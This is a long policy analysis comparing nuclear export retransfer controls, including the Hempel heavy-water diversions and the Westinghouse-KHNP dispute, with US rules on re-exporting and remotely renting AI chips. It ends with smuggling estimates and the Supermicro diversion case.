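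Milhollin (1988) reconstructed what happened next in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry*. He campaigned against lax nuclear exports and his account is written to make a case, but it draws on the documents and names the flights. Hempel's company insisted on using the Liberian-registered West African Airlines instead of the Scandinavian carrier that Norsk Hydro had planned to use. In December, while the loaded Boeing 707 stood on the tarmac in Oslo, the pilot filed a new flight plan for Basel, Switzerland, and the control tower approved it. In Basel the plane took on a further 6.6 tonnes of heavy water, this time Soviet, and flew on through Dubai to Bombay.

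One warning sign was the size of the order, which was for 15 tonnes when Hempel's company usually bought one or two a year. Der Spiegel later reported that the company had named a state research institute at Jülich as the destination. The institute had no use for that much heavy water and never received any, so one telephone call to the institute could have exposed the plan. The certificate required the company to tell the West German authorities when the goods arrived, but neither government seems to have noticed that no report came. The IAEA's matching of exports and imports did not cover heavy water, because heavy water is not nuclear material.

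The press revealed the diversion in April 1988, more than four years later. Norway opened a criminal investigation and asked West Germany to do the same. Hempel's company said that it had bought the water in transit and resold it in Switzerland, and West Germany closed the case, arguing that its laws applied only if the water had entered the country. That argument is hard to reconcile with the certificate, which expressly covered goods that the buyer never imported. Milhollin also accuses West Germany of violating the NPT. That violation is less clear, because the treaty forbids members to provide such goods without safeguards, and West Germany could reply that it had provided nothing.

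Hempel's other deals show how easily a broker could get around individual controls. In 1985 several companies ordered Soviet heavy water in lots of 900, 950 and 700 kilograms, each below the one-ton threshold for Soviet and international controls. They then passed it all to one buyer, and 6.8 tonnes left for India through Switzerland. After Switzerland tightened its law, Hempel sent the next shipment through Amsterdam in January 1986.

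A further 12.5 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water went to Romania in 1986. Romanian records later showed that Romania had sent it on to India. Because a government rather than a broker broke the arrangement, better checks on private buyers would not have helped.

### Remedies after a breach

The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reported that Norway stopped exporting heavy water in March 1989, except for tiny amounts for research. The halt prevented further diversions but put no pressure on India, which had never been an official customer.

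Norway's foreign minister, Thorvald Stoltenberg, then asked India what it had done with the water and proposed negotiations on its return. Down To Earth's *Absurd charge* quotes the dismissive reply of P. K. Iyengar, a leading figure in India's nuclear programme, that India had plenty of heavy water at the time of the alleged theft. The Indian audit suggests otherwise. In 1992 Norway announced that it had no legal means to compel a return. It probably had none because India had bought the water through a smuggler and given Norway no assurances. Only Hempel's company, West Germany and Romania had given any.

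Norway did better with Israel. It sold Israel 20 tonnes of heavy water in 1959, and in exchange got a direct promise of peaceful use and the right to inspect. After a long dispute over inspection, Israel agreed in 1990 to send back about half of the heavy water, which it had been able to use for three decades.

Even when the holder is willing to return the goods, the supplier needs somewhere to put them. By 2011 the United States had taken back more than 1,240 kilograms of its highly enriched uranium from 23 countries and Taiwan, through a voluntary programme rather than by demanding its return. Another 12,400 kilograms was ineligible for the programme, much of it because the United States had no approved way to dispose of that kind of fuel. Australia's agreements provide for the removal of its material after any breach, a broader right than the American one.

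Ending supply is easier because the supplier can do it alone. The threat works best against a country that still needs the supplier, and it can backfire. After the 1978 Act, the United States could no longer send fuel to India's Tarapur power station because India refused full safeguards. India replied that if the United States stopped honouring the deal, India would be free to reprocess the American spent fuel without consent. France took over as supplier in the early 1980s, and the United States lost most of its influence over the plant.

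The supplier can also seek criminal penalties against the people involved. These may deter brokers more than any action between governments, but as Norway found, they depend on the country where the broker lives. A supplier could therefore ask the recipient's government to promise, before the sale, to investigate any suspected diversion and share its findings. Norway could also have asked Bonn to confirm each shipment's arrival, and refused the next licence until it did.

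### Canada's uranium embargo

Consent rights and control over supply can also give a government leverage over partners that have broken no promise. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada asked its uranium customers to accept stricter terms, including the consent rights it still requires. Canada wanted these terms to apply to existing contracts as well as new ones, and gave customers until the end of 1976 to agree.

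The European Community and Japan did not agree to Canada's new terms in time, so Canada stopped shipping uranium to them on 1 January 1977. The Europeans objected most to the veto over reprocessing, which several of them saw as essential to their energy plans. Their utilities had signed contracts on the old terms and could not get the uranium.

Deliveries resumed in 1978. Euratom accepted new conditions that January, but an interim arrangement postponed a final decision on reprocessing until governments finished an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. In December 1981 Canada and Euratom replaced the interim arrangement with terms that let the Europeans reprocess Canadian-obligated fuel within an agreed programme, without asking for consent each time. Canada got its new terms much faster than the United States, which kept shipping and waited until 1996, but Canada did not get the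 case-by-case veto it had sought.

The embargo worked partly because uranium was scarce and expensive in 1977. The same threat would have been less effective during the glut of the following decade. The embargo also showed customers that a supplier could change the terms of a signed contract, which gave them a reason to buy from more countries. A drafter can reduce customers' fear of such changes by stating in the original agreement when the supplier may reopen the terms and what happens to deliveries during the talks.

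### Westinghouse and the South Korean reactor

The United States controls nuclear know-how through separate Energy Department regulations called Part 810. An American company needs authorisation to help a foreign nuclear programme or share reactor technology with it, even if no fuel or equipment leaves the country. For a list of trusted destinations, including South Korea, Poland and the Czech Republic, the rules give general authorisation in advance, and the company mainly has to report what it has done. For others, such as Saudi Arabia, the Secretary of Energy must approve the specific transfer, with the State Department's agreement. The recipient may also need American consent to transfer the technology onward.

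South Korea learned to build its present reactors from an American company, Combustion Engineering, whose nuclear business later became part of Westinghouse. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state utility, developed the design into the APR1400, its own export model. When South Korea sold four of these to the United Arab Emirates in 2009, Westinghouse took part as a subcontractor, and the United States then granted its authorisations without a public dispute.

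By 2022 Westinghouse and KHNP were competing for the same customers. That October, Westinghouse sued KHNP and its parent company in a federal court in Washington. It argued that the APR1400 still contained Westinghouse technology, so KHNP could not share the design with Poland, the Czech Republic or Saudi Arabia without authorisation under Part 810. KHNP replied that the current design was its own.

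KHNP also tried to comply with US export controls by sending the Energy Department a filing on its Czech bid. The department returned it in January 2023 because such filings had to come from an American company or person, which in practice meant Westinghouse, a rival bidder. The rule was meant to give the US government control over sensitive technology, but it also gave Westinghouse a way to hold up KHNP's bid.

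In September 2023 the court dismissed the case, holding that only the Attorney General, not Westinghouse, can sue to enforce this part of the Atomic Energy Act. It did not decide whose technology the reactor contained. Westinghouse appealed, and a separate commercial arbitration continued.

The Czech government chose KHNP in July 2024 to build two reactors at Dukovany. Westinghouse challenged the choice before the Czech competition authority and lost, but American export controls still threatened the deal. In January 2025 the US and South Korean governments signed an understanding on nuclear exports, and the companies announced a settlement about a week later. KHNP signed the Czech contract that June.

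The companies kept the terms secret, but South Korean media reported them in August 2025. For 50 years, KHNP and its parent would buy $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse and pay it $175 million in licence fees for every reactor they exported. The total for the two Czech reactors is $1.65 billion, about 9 percent of the roughly $18 billion contract, although KHNP gets equipment and services for most of the money. The settlement also reportedly left most of Europe and North America to Westinghouse. KHNP's president told legislators that month that the company had withdrawn from Poland.

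Westinghouse seems to have used the export rule mainly as leverage in a commercial dispute. Part 810 exists to prevent proliferation, and neither Poland nor the Czech Republic posed much risk of that. Both are parties to the NPT with Additional Protocols in force, and both were on the Energy Department's list of trusted destinations. Westinghouse did have a legitimate interest in its intellectual property, and a patent or licence dispute could have led to a similar payment.

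The United States also used its influence over South Korean exports for non-proliferation. In May 2021 the two governments agreed to supply reactors only to countries with an Additional Protocol. The American agreement with Saudi Arabia has undercut that policy, and South Koreans could reasonably ask whether the United States wants to control the spread of technology or protect its own sales.

Two changes would make this kind of dispute less likely. The agency could accept applications directly from foreign licensees, so that a competitor would not have to file for them. The parties could also specify in the original technology agreement how much a design must change before the supplier's consent right ends.

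### Whether strict terms lose customers

Exporters have long argued that strict conditions send buyers to laxer suppliers, so that the same amount of nuclear trade takes place under fewer controls. When GAO proposed giving American teams firmer rights of access to foreign sites, the State Department objected that this would make US companies less competitive but offered no evidence.

When one supplier withholds nuclear exports, another sometimes replaces it, as when Soviet and French sales replaced Canadian and American supplies to India. Carriers can be replaced too. In May 1981, according to Milhollin, the American embassy persuaded Luxembourg to stop a cargo airline from carrying Chinese uranium to Argentina, which had refused to promise peaceful use, but Air France delivered the uranium instead.

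Common guidelines now limit buyers' ability to replace one supplier with another. The suppliers' guidelines require full-scope safeguards, which they did not when France began supplying Tarapur. China, which sold uranium and heavy water through Hempel in the 1980s, joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. A buyer that rejects full-scope safeguards therefore has far fewer potential suppliers than India had in 1980.

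The guidelines have not prevented every sale to countries without full-scope safeguards. Russia sent fuel to Tarapur in 2001 over the objections of other members. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, saying it had agreed to them before it joined the group. Because the group decides by consensus, it could not stop either sale.

The guidelines also do little to protect a supplier that demands more than they require, such as a firm veto over reprocessing or detailed yearly accounts, because a competitor can follow the guidelines and still offer easier terms. How much business the stricter supplier loses depends on the product. Australia keeps some of the strictest accounts in the trade, yet it exported uranium worth 1.19 billion Australian dollars in the year to June 2024, enough to meet 8.5 percent of world demand. Reactor buyers also weigh price, financing and construction record,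 so a lost sale rarely shows that the consent terms were the reason.

A supplier that wants stricter terms than the guidelines require is most likely to keep its customers if it first agrees on those terms with its main competitors. The United States and South Korea tried this with their 2021 agreement on the Additional Protocol. The agreement left out Russia, the largest exporter of reactors, and lasted only until one partner wanted to make a sale that didn't meet its terms.

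## Licensing the re-export of AI chips

South Korea's state utility needed American permission to export a reactor that might still contain American technology. The US claims similar authority over AI chips under its export law, which covers nearly every advanced AI chip sold outside China and applies without the agreement of foreign governments.

### How US law follows a chip abroad

Suppose Nvidia ships 1,000 H100 data centre chips from California to a cloud company in Malaysia. Under US law, that shipment is an *export*. If the cloud company then sells the chips to a buyer in Thailand, that is a *re-export*. If it sells them to another Malaysian company, or keeps them but puts them to a different use, that is an *in-country transfer*. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS require a licence for any of the three.

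TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan. US law covers them through the *foreign direct product rule*, which applies to certain foreign-made goods if the maker used listed American technology or software, or a plant whose main equipment derives from them. Every leading chip factory depends on American tools, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to Thailand can need American permission even if it never enters the United States.

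The rule resembles the nuclear suppliers' condition on derived items, but it defines "derived" by listing the technologies and the products. If a chip is a listed product and its maker used a listed technology, the rule applies however small the American contribution was.

In nuclear trade, the supplier has a right to approve retransfers because the buyer's government promised to seek its consent, and the supplier complains to that government if something goes wrong. Malaysia's government has made no such promise about Nvidia chips. American law requires the Malaysian cloud company itself to ask the United States for permission to re-export them, and the same duty applies to whoever buys the chips next, even if they never dealt with Nvidia.

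Washington can therefore change the terms for chips already abroad without negotiating. BIS put its latest rule on public display on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The law exempts such rules from the usual advance notice and public comment. By contrast, after passing its 1978 Act, the United States waited eighteen years for an agreement giving it consent rights over reprocessing in Europe.

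But a right that no foreign government has accepted is harder to enforce. Customs officers in Penang apply Malaysian law, and they have no duty to stop a shipment just because BIS would have refused to license it. A trader with no American assets and no plans to buy more American goods has little to fear from BIS. BIS has much more leverage over a cloud company that will need new chips every year, because it can cut off the company's supply.

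Rapid rule changes also burden honest buyers. BIS changed or clarified its chip rules in January, May and November 2026, but a data centre takes a year or more to build, and its owner expects to use the chips for several years. Japan's utilities wanted 30 years of advance consent for much the same reason.

### H200s for China

US chip rules measure computing power in *total processing performance*, or TPP. TPP is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H200 has more and faster memory but the same processing power, so its TPP is the same.

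Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a *presumption of denial*, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant gave a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

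The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so re-exports of the same chips to China still face a presumption of denial. BIS will presumably refuse if a distributor in Singapore applies to send 500 H200s to a customer in Shanghai. But if Nvidia brings 500 identical chips from Taiwan to the United States and applies to send them to the same customer, BIS will consider the application on its merits.

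BIS did not explain the difference when it published the rule, but one of the conditions suggests a reason. Before the chips leave, an independent laboratory must test a sample of them to confirm that they are no more powerful than the exporter says. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. Chips that went straight from Taiwan or Singapore to China would not go through this check.

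Revenue is probably another reason for routing the chips through the United States. President Trump said in December 2025 that the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds of H200 sales to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the government can tax the chips when they arrive from Taiwan. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips in the same performance range. Re-exporting the chips directly from Taiwan to China would avoid both the tariff and the test.

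The other conditions have few parallels in nuclear trade. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. If AMD had shipped 100,000 MI325Xs to American users, it could send at most 50,000 to China. Nuclear suppliers consider whether a buyer might misuse the goods, but the chip rule also limits China's share of the chips, because the stated aim is to stop China's computing capacity from overtaking America's.

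The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers so that nobody on a US restricted list can rent the chips. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year, which is a manageable number for officials, though a single licence can cover thousands of chips.

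### Chinese-owned companies outside China

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in another country and install chips there instead of in China. Since November 2023, US rules have required a licence to send advanced chips to any company, wherever it is located, if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or *Country Group D:5*, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

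By 2026 some exporters doubted that this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the AI Diffusion Rule, a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. An exporter could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed with it.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not affect the licence requirement, because the requirement was older than that rule. "Until further notice", genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

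BIS could have prevented a year of doubt by adding one sentence to its May 2025 announcement. Anyone who suspends a transfer rule should list the older duties that remain in force, especially if the suspended rule had incorporated some of them.

The two systems also define a risky recipient differently. Nuclear retransfer rules depend mostly on which country will have jurisdiction over the material. For chips, BIS also considers who owns the buyer. That makes sense for a good that companies trade among themselves, but ownership is harder to establish than location, and it can change without anything being shipped. If a Chinese group buys a Malaysian data centre company, the chips stay in the same racks but now belong to a company that would have needed a licence to acquire them.

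Oddly, the January rule gives case-by-case review to a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, while the company's subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This may be because the 50 percent cap counts only shipments to China and Macau, so sales to Chinese-owned sites elsewhere would not count towards it.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

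Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy AI chips could usually rent them. A company in Beijing could, for example, train a model on H100s in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in countries where the chips themselves could not be sent.

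BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closes much of this route. The rule uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used AI, because an executive order changed the official term. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

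The rule controls the end use of the chips rather than treating the rental of computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

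Computing power is significant when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H100s or H200s the sum is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 standard servers with eight chips each. About 330 B200s would be enough.

That is a low threshold by the standards of the leading AI companies. Meta used about 31 million hours of H100 time to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, and 760 chips would need more than four and a half years to provide that much. According to the rule, BIS also wants to limit the running of finished models. The threshold makes more sense for that purpose, because a few hundred chips can serve many users.

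The threshold measures capacity at one time, unlike the IAEA's effective kilogram, which measures an amount that accumulates. A Chinese company could therefore rent 750 H100s for ten years without reaching the threshold. A drafter mainly worried about training would probably also limit chip-hours, since a developer can make up for having fewer chips by using them for longer.

Companies could also get around this limit by splitting their rentals across sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, networked to share work and data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would have about 11 million TPP at each, just under the limit, and 7,000 chips altogether. It would struggle to train one large model across these sites,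 but it could easily run copies of a finished model at each.

BIS's explanation of the rule leaves unclear whether an operator must add its Chinese customers' computing power together, because it refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at the same site, each is well under the limit, but their combined total is over it. A careful operator will add them up until BIS says otherwise. Anyone writing a similar threshold should state whether it applies to each customer, each site or each operator.

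### When the use changes later

The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 3,000 H100s in 2025 for customers in Malaysia and Japan. In March 2027, a Chinese AI company asks to rent 500 of them. The operator needs no licence under the new control because those chips total 7.9 million TPP. In June, the customer asks for 300 more, which would raise the total to 12.6 million TPP, so the operator must get a licence before it agrees. This applies even though no chip has moved, and even if the distributor that sold the chips has since closed.

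The closest nuclear rule requires American consent before a partner reprocesses fuel or alters its "form or content". Both rules control what the holder does with something it lawfully owns and keeps at home. But reprocessing takes a large, conspicuous plant, while a cloud operator can give a new customer access to its chips in minutes.

Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying in that time is not enough, so if BIS is slow, an operator has to choose between dropping a customer and risking its supply of new chips. The rule would be fairer if operators that applied early could keep serving these customers until BIS decided.

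Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about earlier deals contestable. BIS makes assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already serving Chinese customers before the rule. At that time, operators could point to BIS's own advice from 2009 and 2014. Those that relied on it have a strong complaint if BIS now treats their past business as a violation.

The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users of online shops and social media. BIS considers these less of a threat to national security. But the same chips can also train language models, and some Chinese companies, such as ByteDance, do both. The exemption therefore depends on the customer's promise about use and the operator's ability to check it. India's promise to use CIRUS for peaceful purposes had a similar weakness, though "recommender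 system" is a narrower term than "peaceful".

### Licences for five more countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the customer is. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Morrison Foerster says the rule also restores the licence requirements that applied before the AI Diffusion Rule to three older country groups, which include China and much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

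Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone reports the chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says the reports are monthly. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report them, and this will often be the seller, not the American buyer.

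Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. If Microsoft later sold the chips to that competitor, the sale would need a licence because the new owner is not American. The exemption does not lift the separate control on remote access, so Microsoft's suppliers would still need a licence if they knew Microsoft meant to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company in Shanghai.

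BIS has practical reasons to prefer American owners, since it can subpoena the parent company's records and the parent has far more to lose from a violation than a newly formed trading company does. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that may be just as careful. Westinghouse had a similar advantage when only an American company could file South Korea's paperwork. A rule that exempted any operator willing to open its records and accept inspections would serve the same purpose with less favouritism.

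The rule also puts pressure on governments without requiring commitments from them. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it lists import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system as possible responses. Malaysia now has a strong reason to police American chips, but it has not agreed with Washington on what it must do or how its efforts will be judged. A section 123 agreement would set out both in writing.

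### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Close allies would have faced few restrictions, while most other countries would each have had an initial quota of about 790 million TPP over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

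It stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also kept a licence exception for companies that need such chips in manufacturing.

The quotas would have limited the total computing power exported to each country, which individual licences do badly. An official who approves twenty sensible orders for one country may not notice that together they give it more computing power than Washington intended. Nuclear consent rules rarely set national limits of this kind. The January 2026 cap on sales to China does, but it depends on American sales and covers one product at a time.

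### Notice instead of a licence

BIS has also used notice with a waiting period. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which widened the agency's first chip controls a year after their release, created the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception. It applied to less sensitive chips, such as powerful gaming cards that could also run AI models but were not designed or marketed for data centres.

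To use NAC for a shipment to China, the seller had to notify BIS at least 25 days beforehand. BIS then decided whether the shipment could go ahead under the exception or needed a licence. If it needed a licence, the seller could still apply for one, but BIS could refuse.

NAC has probably survived the repeal. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that the AI Diffusion Rule revised NAC and added three exceptions. NAC was already more than a year old, so removing the three exceptions should leave it in place, perhaps with its earlier wording. Under the May 2026 guidance, some licence exceptions could still apply to sales to Chinese-owned companies.

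The 25-day procedure suits goods that are usually harmless. Officials see every transaction but need to act only on the suspicious ones, and the seller knows roughly when it will get an answer. For H100s, BIS has preferred to require licences, which means the seller cannot ship the chips just because officials miss a deadline.

In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a Malaysian permit. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on the Act's control list. The provision requires traders who know or reasonably suspect that such goods will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before the goods leave.

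The notice goes to the Malaysian government, which, unlike BIS, has officers at the port. Malaysia can hold a container under its own law without accepting that American law applies there. The weakness is that the 30-day duty depends on what the trader suspects, and a smuggler is unlikely to report its own shipment. Requiring notice of every shipment above a certain number of chips would be easier to enforce, because the authorities would only have to count the chips, not prove what the trader knew.

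Since November, a Malaysian company that wants to send H100s to Thailand has needed permission from the United States as well as Malaysia. Nuclear fuel can likewise be subject to both Australian and American conditions. Australia and its partners exchange reports, but Malaysia and the United States have not agreed to share what they learn from their two procedures.

### Approved data centres and government promises

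A programme for approved data centres is the closest chip rules have come to nuclear advance consent. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let operators in certain countries apply for a single approval, after which suppliers could export or re-export chips to the approved sites without a licence for each shipment. As with Japan's 30-year consent, officials examined the recipient in advance and did little to review individual shipments.

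Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that, for an operator to be approved, the host country would also have to assure the US government that technology received under the programme would be safe and secure. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote the programme three months later, so an operator that wants to use it should first check which terms the November repeal left in force.

In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required government assurances for the largest chip orders. The rule would have brought the chip trade much closer to the nuclear suppliers' practice.

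There is a good case for asking the buyer's government to make promises about very large orders. An order for 100,000 chips usually uses a national electricity grid, public land and often state money, so that government is already involved. It can inspect the site and prosecute people whom American courts cannot reach. For an order of 50 chips, negotiating such a promise would take far more effort than the risk justifies.

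Buyers would have objected to depending on diplomacy for ordinary business equipment. A company whose country was in a trade dispute with Washington might have waited months for a promise unrelated to its own conduct. A threshold based on order size would also have encouraged buyers to split their orders, as Hempel did with Soviet heavy water, so the rule would have had to count everything one buyer and its affiliates ordered over a year or more.

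### China's claim over rare earths

Like the United States, China claims authority over goods that have left its territory. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export products containing certain Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. The requirement would apply if the rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value, or if the maker had used Chinese technology to mine, refine or process them. China would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips.

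Both parts of China's claim resemble American rules. The United States usually controls a foreign product with American parts only if those parts exceed 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for some destinations. The November rule drops this minimum for data centres that serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The part of the claim about Chinese technology works like the foreign direct product rule. American officials called China's claim an overreach, although the United States itself requires licences for Taiwanese chips shipped to Malaysia.

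China suspended its rare-earth rules for a year in November 2025, under a trade truce with the United States. In return, the United States suspended its *affiliates rule*, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least half. China's suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. The American suspension was due to end a day earlier, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. The United States is unlikely to have done this if it expected China to start enforcing the rare-earth rules, so China has probably held off enforcing them. The extension lasts only two months, which gives companies little basis for planning.

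China suspended the rules that would cover products made in other countries, but kept its older licensing of rare earths that leave its own territory. It can revive the suspended rules without anyone else's agreement. If it did, a company that makes chip equipment in the Netherlands could need permission from both Washington and Beijing for the same sale, and one might approve it while the other refused. Nuclear suppliers have largely avoided such conflicts because they negotiated their conditions with the buyer and coordinated them with each other.

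### Chip rules and their nuclear counterparts

| Chip rule | Nearest nuclear rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| US licence for a re-export or in-country transfer | US consent to a retransfer under a section 123 agreement | US law binds the company directly; its government has promised nothing |
| Foreign direct product rule | Suppliers' condition on derived items | Applies without the buyer's agreement and lists the technologies that count |
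| H200-class exports from the United States to China | Case-by-case consent | Also limits China's share of sales and requires testing in the United States |
| Re-exports of the same chips to China | A ban that the holder of the right can waive | BIS can approve an exception without changing the rule |
| Licence for Chinese-owned companies abroad | Bar on transfers to "unauthorized persons" | Depends on where the parent company has its headquarters |
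| Control on data centres serving D:5 customers | Consent to reprocess or alter material | Applies above 12,000,000 TPP, and the chips need not move |
| Reports on chips for US-owned companies in five countries | General authorisation with reports under Part 810 | Trust depends on the owner's nationality, not the destination |
| NAC | Notice with a waiting period | An objection leads to a licence application |
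| Malaysia's 30-day notice | Advance notice to the IAEA | The receiver can stop the shipment, but the duty depends on the trader's suspicion |
| Approved data centres (2024) | Advance consent, as for Japan | Covers approved sites, not a whole national programme |
| Draft withdrawn in March 2026 | Government assurances under the suppliers' guidelines | Would have applied only to the largest orders |
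| China's suspended rare-earth rules | Conditions on obligated material | China imposed them without an agreement and set a minimum share of value |

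## Detecting AI chips that move without a licence

BIS can refuse to license the re-export of an AI chip, but smugglers do not apply for licences. By the end of 2025, they had moved chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to the median estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. The estimate does not count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

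### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch estimated chip smuggling into China using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it added up the cases it found in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. (A B200 counts as more than two H100s.) It then lowered that total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in restricted chips by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers.

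| Estimate of smuggling through 2025 | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, from known cases | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch, from dealers in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median guess, which draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about 25 percent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 percent, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and just under 190,000 at 80 percent.

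The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch took many of its assumptions about dealers from the same work. Epoch's list of cases is separate evidence, but two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of it, and no court has tried either.

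### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by the American company Supermicro. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. The firm then allegedly had a shipping company repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

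Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment says that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data centre space for its purchases. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of the real ones. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to peel off serial number stickers and then putting them on the replicas.

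Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). Of the other two defendants, Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

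If the allegations are true, the first failure was Company-1's false claim to be the end user. In 2025 a seller could send these servers to several Southeast Asian countries without a licence, so the seller's own staff may have been the main check on that claim, and two of its senior people were allegedly working to mislead them. The November 2026 rule now requires a licence for four of those countries, but an official in Washington would have seen much the same false papers.

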